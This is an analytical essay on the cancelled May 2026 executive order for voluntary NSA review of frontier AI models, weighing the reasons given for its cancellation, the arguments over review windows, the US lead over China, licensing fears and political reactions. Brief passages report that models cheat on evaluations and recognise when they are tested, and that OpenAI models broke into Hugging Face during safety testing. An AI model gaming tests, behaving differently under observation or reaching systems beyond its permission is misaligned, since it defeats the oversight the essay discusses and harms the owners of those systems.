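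Semafor's version is harder to test against the denials, because people can lobby White House staff without calling the president. Kahn also mentions reported efforts to get Vice President Vance's staff to raise concerns with Trump. Musk said he did not know the order's contents, which makes it less likely that he took part in such a detailed campaign, though people at his companies could have.

The claim about Musk's and Zuckerberg's calls spread faster than the doubts about it. Kahn's article, published on Friday afternoon, presents the calls as part of the campaign to stop the order and does not mention either denial. The Hill was more careful, writing only that the two had "reportedly" spoken with Trump on Thursday. On the available evidence, they probably spoke to him that day, but probably too late to have caused the cancellation.

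### The chief executives who could not come

Four people familiar with the planning gave Politico another explanation, unrelated to policy. They said the signing was delayed partly because several leading chief executives had been invited at short notice and could not attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were expected to send more junior people. Some of Nextgov's four sources and the two who spoke to NBC News gave the same explanation, though some of these sources may again be the same people.

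The absences are well supported, and they fit the late invitations. They also help to explain how executives could be flying on Thursday morning while the best-known ones stayed at home. The absences could easily have mattered to Trump. In the Oval Office he called the event "a press conference", then corrected himself: "it was a signing, actually". Axios describes the plan as a photo opportunity with chief executives standing around the president. It would have been much less impressive with their deputies instead.

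The missing guests are unlikely to have been the main cause, though. Trump could have blamed the schedule and moved the ceremony to the following week. Instead, he told the press that the text was bad and said the next day that it raised "many" concerns, which embarrassed his staff far more. Officials also needed more than a week of further negotiation to get the order back to him, which would not have been necessary just to find a date when everyone was free.

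The guest list could still have affected the timing. It would have been more awkward to cancel on Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, when they were on their way to the Oval Office than to cancel on their deputies. If Trump was hesitating after Sacks's call, the thin attendance gave him one less reason to go ahead.

### The 14-day window and Trump's dislike of regulation

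Three of Politico's sources mentioned the industry's push for a 14-day window. WIRED later gave the dispute over the window's length more weight than the first reports had. Its sources said Trump scrapped the May version after AI companies and Sacks warned that a 90-day window was too burdensome for such a fast-changing industry.

The industry did not have one position. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that OpenAI supported the order, and Kahn reports that Anthropic had indicated support for voluntary vetting. A company can favour a review and still want it to be short, so a request for 14 days was not necessarily an attempt to block the order. Sacks seems to have objected both to the length of the review and to the review itself. He asked the drafters for a shorter window and then, according to the officials, told Trump that the whole system was dangerous.

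Later events suggest that the length of the window was a real sticking point. The shorter window was the main change in the text that Trump signed on June 2, and one of Axios's sources credits it to Sacks. It may also have been the easiest thing to concede, since officials could shorten the window without reopening the arguments about which agency would do what.

Trump himself gave his dislike of regulation as the reason for the cancellation, so this explanation relies least on anonymous sources. But it doesn't explain why the plan changed between Wednesday and Thursday. He had disliked regulation throughout the weeks when his chief of staff and treasury secretary worked on the order, and on Wednesday he was still expected to sign. Sacks's intervention is the only new event before the cancellation that several sources describe.

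Most of these explanations are compatible. Trump was unenthusiastic about the order, companies had been complaining about the 90 days, and several of the guests who would have made the ceremony worthwhile were not coming. A call from someone he trusted on AI, made when the staff had no chance to reply, could then have been enough to make him cancel. This would explain the cancellation without Musk or Zuckerberg, even if they encouraged Trump afterwards.

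Trump would probably have signed the 90-day version if Sacks had not called that Thursday. The claim that Trump "just hates regulation" is unlikely to fully explain the cancellation, because twelve days later he signed an order with the same voluntary review.

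## The arguments for and against voluntary review before release

The order's opponents never published a full statement of their case. Most of it is known from officials' accounts of what David Sacks told Trump, and from analysts who shared some of his worries. It amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Developers already let the government test their models, so an order adds little.
2. A voluntary review will become de facto licensing, either soon or under a later president.
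3. Review delays releases, including routine updates to existing models.
4. Delay costs the United States its lead over China.

If developers already submit to testing and the United States is still ahead, then testing has not ended its lead so far. An opponent can reply that the existing tests are short and informal, and that the order would have made them longer and harder to refuse. That is a fair reply, but the opponent's case then depends on how long the review lasts and whether a company can really refuse it.

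### Whether developers already cooperate

Five developers had testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and CSIS doubted that even the signed order would change how they dealt with the government in practice. Meta was not among the five, although the White House had invited it to the signing.

But testers can get poor access. Some outside evaluators had only days with a new model when they used to have weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation group METR, said these problems arise because companies give access voluntarily: "you have to stay on their good side." CAISI may get better treatment than private groups, but it also depends on the companies' goodwill.

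The May draft would still have relied on the companies' cooperation, but it would have created an official expectation of review and a standard procedure for it. The companies' existing cooperation suggests that the order was unnecessary, but it equally suggests that the order would have placed little burden on them.

### From voluntary review to a licence

A president would need legal authority to require a formal licence for AI models. Two weeks before the planned signing, Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, looked for a statute that would allow compulsory review and did not find a good one. They quickly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act. The Defense Production Act lets a president put defence contracts ahead of other work, subsidise critical goods and collect information from industry. Ball and Frazier read the information-collecting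 power as a power to inspect a company's books, records and property, and thought that forcing a company to disclose a model did not fit it easily. They did not list export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic on June 12.

The government could more easily make the review compulsory in practice through its own purchasing. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, describes how this could work. An agency that buys AI software starts by giving bidders a better rating if their model has been through the review. Taking part is still optional, but bidders who don't are more likely to lose the contract. Later the agency makes participation a minimum condition. Contractors then write that condition into their agreements with suppliers, so it reaches developers who never signed a federal contract. None of these steps formally requires a licence,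 so the no-licensing clause stays intact.

Tillipman cites precedents for voluntary frameworks becoming requirements. FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services, began as guidance from the White House budget office. It soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information, although industry resistance narrowed it and delayed it for years. Tillipman doesn't count the frameworks that stayed voluntary, so these examples don't show how often this happens.

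The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) expects developers to face pressure to join even without government contracts. If most developers join, the firm argues, joining will become the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out will risk its reputation. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the signed order as compulsory in practice from the first day, because developers would fear the consequences of refusing the president. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic made this worry plausible.

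Events in June are good evidence that developers found it difficult to refuse the administration, but much weaker evidence that a voluntary review would be the cause. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress considers these steps part of a de facto licensing system. But the voluntary framework was not due until August 1, so the government restricted both companies' models before there was a framework that could have become a licensing requirement.

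A later president's actions are harder to judge. The drafters were right that no order could bind a future president, but it's easier to make an existing review compulsory than to build one from nothing. By then the government would have a test, trained staff and companies used to submitting their models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, objected to the signed order for this reason, saying it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". His colleague Samuel Hammond was less worried.

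Sacks became less worried after the signing, though he still thought officials should watch for "mission creep". He relied on the no-licensing clause and on his belief that Trump would not allow a licensing regime. But the May draft had also contained that clause, and trusting Trump does not address what the next president might do, which Sacks had warned about in May.

### How much a review delays a release

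A review delays a release only if it lasts longer than the developer's other preparations. Suppose a company plans to spend six weeks testing a newly trained model before giving it to trusted partners. If the government gets access when those tests begin, a 30-day review causes no delay, while a 90-day review delays the release by 48 days. If the company needs only two weeks for testing, the delays are 16 and 76 days.

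The length of the window therefore mattered a great deal. Ball and Frazier had proposed starting tests two or three weeks before general release. The LessWrong commentary favoured having an order but still called 90 days longer than an entire product cycle. Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying new models. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the May draft, accepted that 90 days was a real drawback and that a company that took part would release its model later than one that didn't.

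The 90 days were a maximum, so the average review might have been much shorter. But the worry about licensing applies to the length of a review too, because a company that can't comfortably refuse a review probably can't comfortably end one after a week either.

Sacks also warned that small updates would need review, which the drafters denied. The order's text gives him some support, because it would have covered any model whose hacking ability exceeded a threshold, even if the model was only slightly better than the previous one. If Mythos exceeded the threshold, a slightly improved version would too, unless the NSA raised the threshold first.

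After the signing, Sacks said officials had agreed to apply the order only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to an update like the one from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8. The LessWrong commentary interpreted the order differently, and added that Opus 4.8 was substantially better at hacking than 4.7. People could therefore disagree about which updates count as a "step-change". Whether routine updates face a delay depends on how the NSA uses its discretion, which outsiders can't see.

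Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, noted that even the signed order sets no firm deadline for the government to decide whether a model is covered or to advise on which trusted partners should get it. A cautious developer could wait some time for an answer before the 30 days began.

### The lead over China

Trump's main stated reason for postponing the order was the US lead over China. Most measurements of that lead compare closed American models with the best open-weight models, which are a reasonable substitute for the best Chinese models because the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire in July described Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as probably both the most capable Chinese model and the best open-weight one.

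The estimates for 2026 mostly lie between three and five months:

- Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that combines many tests.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), updated in September, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from data on how long a task models can complete.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3. The American open-weight model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

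But Kimi K3 is far behind the top American models in hacking ability, which is what the order was about. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that it scored 32.2% in the joint American and British assessment in July, against their average of 76.2%. These percentages can't be converted into a lag in months.

Raschka's figure supports the opponents' best argument. If an American company could release a model on March 1 and a Chinese company released an equally good one 93 days later, on June 2, a review that took the full 90 days would delay the American model until May 30 and leave it a lead of three days. A 30-day delay would leave a lead of 63 days. Anyone who cares about which country's models the world uses has good reason to object to the longer window.

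But this would delay the release of models, not their development. In the example, the American company has had the finished model since March 1. It can use the model for research and to write its own software, and it can start training the next one. The draft would not have required it to stop any of this. If the next model also faces a 90-day review, it too comes out 90 days late, but the delays don't add up to 180. The company's released models stay one review period behind its internal ones, which keep improving at nearly the same speed.

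Development would slow somewhat. The company would start earning money from the model and learning from its customers later, and some of its staff would have to help the government's testers. Other American firms would also have to wait to build on the model. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention the "compounding cost" of slower development as a sincere reason to oppose the order, and it could compound in these ways. In their reported arguments, opponents don't estimate the size of these effects, which are unlikely to slow research by close to 90 days per model.

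The comparison also assumes that Chinese companies face no reviews of their own. Matt Petit, a contributor to deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues' *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026), a collection of comments from the Atlantic Council, points out that the Chinese government requires safety evaluations and political approval before release. Chinese developers have narrowed the gap under that system. (Petit thinks they benefit from rapid adoption by industry once the government has approved a model.)

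Early review could even widen the American lead in national security. Jen Roberts, another contributor, expects the NSA to learn a great deal about what frontier models can do in an attack, well before rivals can use them. A 90-day review window could plausibly erode the American lead in sales and influence abroad, but the argument that delay would erode its lead in research is weak.

### Six models in three months

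Chilson also questioned whether the government could review so many models, noting that companies had recently released six in three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who recount his argument, shared his doubt, at least about CAISI's resources.

The average number of models under review at once equals the number that arrive each month multiplied by the number of months each review lasts. Six models in three months is two a month, so with a 90-day window the government would be reviewing an average of six models at any time.

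| Review window | Models under review at once, if all are covered | If one in three is covered |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 6 | 2 |
| 30 days | 2 | 0.7 |
| 14 days | about 1 | 0.3 |

The middle column assumes that every release counts as a covered frontier model and that every review uses the full window, both of which are unlikely. The last column assumes that only one release in three has strong enough hacking abilities to be covered, and even the 90-day window then seems manageable. These are averages, and developers often release models close together, so the busiest weeks would be worse.

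A longer review window also means more models are under review at once, but not necessarily more work. If testing a model takes a team two weeks and two models arrive each month, one team stays busy whether each model is held for 14 days or 90. Officials would need more staff only if they used the extra time for more testing, though they would have to keep more unreleased models secure at the same time.

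CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, which gives a rough idea of what is feasible. If it did them all after its first agreements in August 2024, it averaged about two a month, the same as Chilson's rate. But the evaluations may have been much lighter than a classified test by the NSA.

Good tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models, told Axios about a request to build a harder hacking test with real, unpublished flaws. He said the company would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. The NSA may have its own supply of such flaws, but few people can do this work, as Ferren and Nguyen warn. Chilson's point is a good argument for a narrow definition and a short review window, but a weak one against having any review.

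### Favoured partners, a secret threshold and foreign governments

Some objections would apply even if reviews took no time. The draft let officials help choose the trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model early can repair its systems before its competitors can, and a software company can start building products with it. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that this would let officials "pick winners and losers". The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to the Democratic National Committee.

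The draft would not have prevented that, but publishing the criteria, or at least a list of partners, would have addressed much of this objection with little harm to security.

People who agreed on little else criticized the classified threshold. Ball complained that most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance and so would not know whether the government's rules covered the model they were training. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the order required no unclassified report to Congress and gave no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. By contrast, the government publishes its criteria for drugs and cars, and courts and outside experts can eventually examine the records.

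A company that disagreed with the NSA would have had no one to appeal to. Tillipman notes that a bidder can challenge the visible terms of a federal contract, but the challenge might never cover the secret test behind them.

It makes sense to keep some of this secret, because developers who knew the test questions could train their models to do well or badly on them. Hammond suggested that the NSA keep its questions private but let anyone submit a model and see its score. Tillipman would publish the method and what the threshold means, and put only the details of threats in a classified annex. Both wanted CAISI to run the public side. These proposals seem better than the order's arrangement, because they protect the test without keeping the rule secret. The May draft neither required them nor ruled them out.

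Axios reported that allied governments' access during the window was also unresolved. According to the LessWrong commentary, the same wording in the signed order could also shut out private evaluators and the security teams at Google and Microsoft, which are among the best testers available.

Hammond and Hickok thought an NSA review would make foreign customers trust American models less. Ropes & Gray saw a related problem for foreign developers, who might get into trouble at home for giving their models to an American spy agency. One sentence allowing developers to share models with allied governments could have settled the question of access, but it would have done little to reduce distrust of the NSA's role.

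### Time to patch before attackers have the model

Supporters mainly argued that defenders need a head start. According to Ball and Frazier, a developer learns what its model can do weeks or months before the hospitals, towns and small businesses that attackers might use it against. In their example, a company releases a strong hacking model a few days before an election. Even if nobody attacks, the losing side could claim that someone did, and local officials would have had no time to prepare.

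They proposed that CAISI test the model and pass its results to CISA. If the CISA director found that a significant cyber incident was likely to occur imminently, the director could use an existing federal fund to help state governments and private organisations look for weaknesses and protect their networks. This would not have required a new law.

Ball later asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make the models safer. They could probably do very little, but the review was mainly meant to make other systems safer without changing the model.

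A short window limits how much software maintainers can fix. Anthropic reported in May that serious open-source bugs took two weeks to fix on average. In a 14-day window, maintainers would usually finish patches only for flaws reported on the first day, and users would still have to install them. Raul Brens Jr. of the Atlantic Council doubted that even 30 days was enough, since the government had needed about two months to respond to Mythos.

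The patching argument was also weaker for the May draft because the government would have had up to 90 days of access before trusted partners got the model. A bank could have waited three months for a tool it needed for its own defence. Officials could have passed on the flaws they found, but the experience with Firefox suggests that companies that maintain important software do best when they can run the model on their own code. For patching, 30 days of government access followed by 60 days with partners would be more useful than 90 days with the government alone.

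Even a well-run head start helps only against certain attacks. Ferren thinks criminals may still find it cheaper to buy stolen passwords than to have a model build a new exploit. Researchers have also reproduced Mythos-style reasoning about vulnerabilities with open-weight systems. If a Chinese open-weight model is only three to seven months behind, American companies can delay the danger by about that long at most. Sacks took this as a reason not to restrict American companies. Supporters can also take it as a reason to start patching as early as possible, and their argument is stronger, because once a flaw is fixed, attackers can't exploit it with a Chinese model either.

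### What happens without an order

Frazier and Rozenshtein thought that those who celebrated the cancellation were mistaken about what they had won, because the government would still want access to dangerous models. Without an order, it would get access through private conversations, on terms that changed from case to case. They quoted Ball's description of this arrangement as "opaque and essentially lawless".

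White House officials had no published rule to apply when they rejected Anthropic's plan to share Mythos more widely, and Anthropic had no procedure for appealing. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council makes a related argument for the signed order: a standard process for releasing models safely would spare other developers from having to invent their own, as Anthropic did for Mythos.

This did not persuade Ball that the order was good. He had argued for a short review run by CAISI with public tests, but the White House produced a longer one in which the NSA set a secret threshold. According to the LessWrong commentary, when the order seemed dead, he thought its system was probably worse than nothing. Chilson was more favourable to the signed version, saying that the informal approach might already be arbitrary and that the order could improve on it.

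I think the difficulty for Frazier and Rozenshtein is that

 the draft would not have closed the informal channel. It created an orderly process for companies that used it, but it did not tell officials to stop making private requests. In June the government intervened against Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks of the signing. A defender of the order can say that the framework was not ready yet. Still, a process that officials can ignore whenever they are worried enough offers companies limited protection.

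Frazier and Rozenshtein also argue that review could speed up the use of AI, because large companies and operators of critical infrastructure may hesitate to adopt a new model if they don't know its risks. This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that companies were holding back for this reason. The draft's test was also poorly suited to reassuring companies, because it measured how dangerous a model was in an attacker's hands, which is not a good guide to whether a bank can use it safely. Tillipman describes the designation as a risk label and warns against reading it as a seal of approval. If the results stay classified, most customers will never see them.

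Lastly, Frazier and Rozenshtein expect that a review process created after a disaster would go too far. If criminals used a newly released model to break into thousands of companies at once and no process existed, a White House under great political pressure would improvise one in days. They argue that people who dislike regulation should therefore prefer a mild and carefully written version now. Ball and Frazier had made a similar appeal to the companies, telling them that a voluntary scheme was the best way to keep a compulsory one "off the table".

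An opponent can use the same argument against voluntary review, because a panicked government could quickly make an existing review compulsory. Which danger is greater depends on how officials would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened. But the supporters' argument has one clear advantage, because staff who had already reviewed several models would at least know which measures work.

### The case for compulsory testing

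Some critics thought the order too weak because a voluntary review can't bind, in Just Security's words, "the developer who would rather not be bound". The review covers careful companies but misses reckless ones, which need it most. A company that cooperates today may also stop when a competitor is about to overtake it.

Just Security accepts that compulsory approval would be hard to design for most dangers of AI, because experts disagree about how to measure them. It considers hacking an exception, because testers can check whether a flaw exists and whether a model exploits it. The order told the government to develop such a test, which would remove the main technical obstacle to a mandate and leave only the political decision.

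This is half right. Breaking into a test system is solid evidence that a model can do so, but a model may fail because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat in evaluations and recognise when someone is testing them. A compulsory test could therefore identify some dangerous models well enough to require extra precautions for those that cross the threshold, but approval would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

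A mandate would also need an act of Congress to be secure, because the president has few powers here. And it would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights, so the foreign developers that Just Security mentions would remain largely out of reach. The case for a mandate is much stronger for American companies, because they build the most capable models and a court can fine them. At least one of them was open to the idea. In June Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

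Other critics thought that testing at release was too late, whether or not it was compulsory. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, said that a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or internal tests. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing, before any release. A review like the one in the May draft could have begun before the break-in only if OpenAI had asked for it early enough.

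According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball came to favour having independent, government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework, instead of having officials clear models one by one. Auditors could also look at how a company handles models that it uses only internally. This approach would remove the need for a queue before each release, which was the opponents' main practical complaint.

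### Disagreements about facts and about values

Several of these disputes are about facts. Officials could count how many models pass the threshold and how many days each review adds to a release. They could also check how many flaws had patches by the end of the window, and whether companies that joined fell behind in research. If 30-day reviews caused no delays, most of the argument about China would disappear. The argument for patching would also be much weaker if maintainers fixed almost nothing in that time. Outsiders can't settle either question while the government keeps the results secret.

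Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. For example, Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary review together but later disagreed about the order. Frazier, writing with Rozenshtein, listed its drawbacks, including the secret threshold and the power to favour certain firms, and judged them worth accepting because of the threat from hacking. Ball knew of the same drawbacks and called the signed order a mistake, though only a small or medium-sized one. They disagreed partly about what officials would do, and partly about how much secret government power to accept in exchange for better protection against attacks.

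The dispute over China is also partly about values. Even if measurements showed that a review shortens the American lead on the market by 30 days, they couldn't settle whether 30 days of sales and influence are worth more than 30 days in which a rural hospital is harder to attack. The companies would bear most of the losses from waiting, while much of the benefit would go to people who will never use their models.

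## How politicians, companies and commentators reacted

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote on Substack on May 22, the day after Trump called off the signing, that the United States cannot lead in AI if its policy depends on "whichever billionaire gets the President on the phone last". Going by press reports of the draft, he said that a voluntary review of some models did not go "nearly far enough" for a technology changing this fast. He complained that Trump had dropped even this "modest step" because a few powerful technology executives objected. *READ*, a release from Kelly's office, reprints the main passages of the post.

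Given the denials from Musk and Meta, Kelly's plural "billionaires" may be wrong, but Sacks's call alone would be enough for his criticism.

Kelly, a former Navy pilot and astronaut, drew on his career to argue that people who work with dangerous systems test them, make plans and build safeguards, and that none of this is "anti-innovation". In the passages from his office, he does not say whether the tests should be compulsory or what should happen to a model that does badly on them.

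Senator Mark Kelly's main alternative was a plan he had released eight months earlier. His office's release, *Kelly Releases AI for America*, describes an AI Horizon Fund. The leading AI companies would pay into it, and the money would go to workers, infrastructure and responsible deployment. The release warns of 12 million job transitions by 2030 and of data centres using up to 12% of the country's electricity. Axios' *Mark Kelly* (2025) called him a potential 2028 presidential candidate who wanted to become a major Democratic voice on AI. The plan deals mostly with jobs and energy, and the fund would not have determined whether a new model could break into a bank's computer systems.

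Kelly has made other proposals that are closer to the subject of the order. He has called for "clear enforceable standards", transparency requirements and technical guardrails, CyberScoop reported. He and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, also introduced a bill that would have the NSA write guidance on protecting American AI from foreign adversaries, according to *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*. That guidance would help companies keep attackers out of their AI systems, whereas the May draft dealt with the harm the models could do to others. In September 2026, Kelly criticised Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson on the Senate floor for not taking the dangers of AI seriously, according to Blog for Arizona's *In a Senate Floor Speech, Arizona Senator Mark Kelly Calls for a* (2026).

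### Other members of Congress

Democrats generally treated the delay as proof that the administration defers to Big Tech, according to public affairs firm FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026), which summarizes events up to May 29.

Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argued in the Washington Post on May 22 that the government should be a "referee" on AI safety and not a "regulator". Under his planned bill, CAISI would identify the frontier models that meet the industry's best safety practices, and federal law would shield the companies behind them from state liability law. That protection would be a much larger reward for developers than anything in the May draft, but people harmed by an approved model could lose some of their claims in state court.

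Two Republican senators, Jim Banks of Indiana and Tom Cotton of Arkansas, wrote to the heads of the intelligence agencies about China on the day of the cancellation, according to FGS Global. They wanted the agencies to monitor China's leading AI scientists, its data centres and the smuggling of advanced chips. They also asked for a list of capabilities that the United States must reach first or keep China from reaching at all, and cited Mythos as an example of a system that would be dangerous in Chinese hands. Someone who shares these concerns could support the order, because the NSA would have seen early what such models can do, or oppose it for the reason Trump gave.

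A much stricter bill than the order was already before the Senate. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) explains that the bill would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model commercially until it met the programme's safety criteria. This is the kind of licensing requirement that Sacks feared.

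Congress had not passed any general AI law. The White House had published a four-page framework for legislation by March, and NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) found Republican support for it but little movement. On June 4, two days after Trump signed the revised order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of a federal framework, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte's office announced it as a text for comment before formal introduction. The bill would make AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue publish how they handle catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and deployment decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The same week, Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called overriding state AI laws a "non-starter".

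### The letter from Bannon and his allies

On Friday, May 15, a few days before the planned signing, Humans First, a conservative group from the other side of Trump's own movement, sent him a letter with more than 60 signatures. The best-known signatory was Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term who now hosts the *War Room* podcast and has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*.

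Reports differ on what the letter asked for. Gizmodo, introducing the leaked draft, wrote that the signatories had urged Trump to sign "the executive order", meaning the one he had just cancelled. The letter, which Axios published on May 18, went further than that order by supporting policies that require "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems* reports that the group wanted Trump to impose these requirements by executive order. An earlier Gizmodo article, *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release*, also describes an order that would require vetting. Bannon himself told Axios that "we must have mandatory testing and government approval".

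The dates also suggest that the letter was not an endorsement of the May draft. The White House only began sending industry officials the details on May 19, four days after Humans First wrote, so most of the signatories had probably never seen them. The draft would have disappointed them anyway, because its review was voluntary and covered only hacking ability, while their concerns in the letter also included bioweapons, elections and the manipulation of financial markets.

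The letter compares powerful AI to nuclear materials, which the government strictly controls, and to aircraft, which it certifies. It also makes the populist complaint that "unelected elites" are experimenting on the public. Around three dozen of the signatories were church leaders. The others, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, included the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for AI regulation for years out of concern that AI could threaten humanity's existence. The letter was therefore partly a joint effort by religious conservatives and the people whom accelerationists call doomers.

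Daniel Schiff, who studies AI governance at Purdue University, doubted that one letter would change policy. He took the coalition more seriously because it has money, works within the states, can fund candidates and can talk to church groups. Axios noted that even White House officials who wanted testing had backed away from government approval. Vice President Vance tried to speak to both sides at a press briefing on May 19, saying that Trump wanted to win the AI race but "we also want to make sure that we're protecting people", Fortune reported.

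The people who welcomed the cancellation mostly did so anonymously, like the Axios source who called the order unnecessary. Sacks, who posted on X about unnecessary regulation, was the main exception. Axios concluded that the accelerationists had won "for now". It also reported that people pushing for regulation had been relieved that the order was coming and no longer knew whether it would ever appear.

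### What Republican voters told pollsters

On May 22 the Future of Life Institute released a survey of Republican voters. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% thought it should have the power to block models that pose a national security threat.

Kahn's article doesn't give the sample size or the exact questions. More people supported blocking models than testing them, even though blocking is a far stronger power. The most likely explanation is the phrase "national security threat", since few Republicans would want to be seen ignoring one. A question that mentioned delays or China's progress might have drawn less support. The sponsor also wants regulation, and one of its staff had signed the Humans First letter a week earlier, so the survey and the letter are not independent evidence of a revolt among Trump's voters.

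Polling by Vanderbilt University, which is not campaigning on the issue, had similar results. It found that more Republicans than Democrats favoured regulating AI, NPR reported in March. Kahn adds that many polls have found that most Americans, including most Republicans, fear what AI will do to jobs.

Most Republican voters were therefore probably open to regulation in the spring of 2026. It is less clear whether they cared that Trump had cancelled this particular order. The institute's two reported survey results don't cover a voluntary review, and voters can favour testing without basing their vote on it. Michael Kleinman, the institute's head of US policy, expected the pressure to grow, because Mythos was only the first model of its kind and opinion was "solidifying on both the left and the right".

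### What the companies wanted

Technology companies broadly supported testing, according to Axios, but only two of the six main American developers were known to favour the order.

| Company | Reported position on the May draft | Agreement with CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In favour, according to Semafor and Kahn | Yes |
| Anthropic | In favour of voluntary vetting, according to Kahn | Yes |
| Google | Commented on earlier wording; no reported view of the final text | Yes |
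| Microsoft | No reported view | Yes |
| Meta | Disputed the timing of Zuckerberg's call; no reported view of the text | No |
| xAI | No immediate reply to Axios; Musk said he did not know the contents | Yes |

OpenAI's support is less certain than it appears in the table, because Semafor attributed it to one unnamed person. But it is consistent with the company's later statements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all praised the revised order as an important step when Trump signed it, according to Fortune (2026).

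Anthropic had the clearest interest in a settled procedure. As Kahn points out, the White House had examined Anthropic's plans for Mythos far more closely than OpenAI's wider sharing of GPT-5.5. A common threshold would have put both companies under the same rule. But Anthropic would have had to accept an examiner from the department that had blacklisted it.

OpenAI had different incentives. It was doing rather well without an order, and a 90-day review would have slowed it down. But an order could have made the government's treatment of the company more predictable, since officials might otherwise treat its next model as they had treated Mythos.

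Google and Microsoft had conflicting interests. As developers of models, they might have to wait for the government. But they also maintain software that almost everyone uses, and had been among Anthropic's first partners for Mythos. As trusted partners, they could expect early access to their rivals' models, after the same wait.

Meta would have faced the largest change because it had no testing agreement with CAISI. But commercial interest alone does not explain why Meta or xAI would oppose the order. Only models above the NSA's threshold would have gone through review, so a company with models below the threshold could have kept releasing them while its strongest competitors waited. Opposing the order would make more sense for a company that expected to cross the threshold soon or shared Sacks's fear of licensing.

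Cai and colleagues reported that Sacks stepped in amid complaints from "some tech companies", but did not name the companies. Two of the leading developers apparently wanted the order signed, so Gizmodo's view that the cancellation was one more case of the administration giving the AI industry what it wants is too simple.

While the order was stalled, OpenAI was also pushing for AI regulation in the states. People with knowledge of the matter told Semafor that the White House had approved the effort, which was surprising after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Congress was stuck, and FGS Global, summarising a Politico article, describes a state-by-state campaign for tech-friendly rules. If enough large states passed similar laws, OpenAI would have something close to a national standard that it had helped to write, without waiting for Congress. But states might add their own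 requirements, leaving the company with the patchwork of laws that the industry has long complained about.

If Semafor's sources are right, the administration was threatening some state laws while quietly approving a company's campaign for other state laws. Critics saw the same kind of informal bargaining in the cancelled signing.

### Complaints about the way Trump decided

Frazier and Rozenshtein, two law professors, published the fullest criticism of the process on May 26. They were troubled by how little it took to stop such a mild order. They believed the opponents really objected to the government having "any settled role at all", and that the administration would consider nothing stronger than a voluntary scheme, which should have been the minimum. They also saw no dependable way to resolve disagreements about frontier AI inside the White House, even though they expected the next three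 years to be decisive for the technology. They thought policy would depend on whomever Trump had spoken to last, which is almost exactly what Kelly had written four days earlier.

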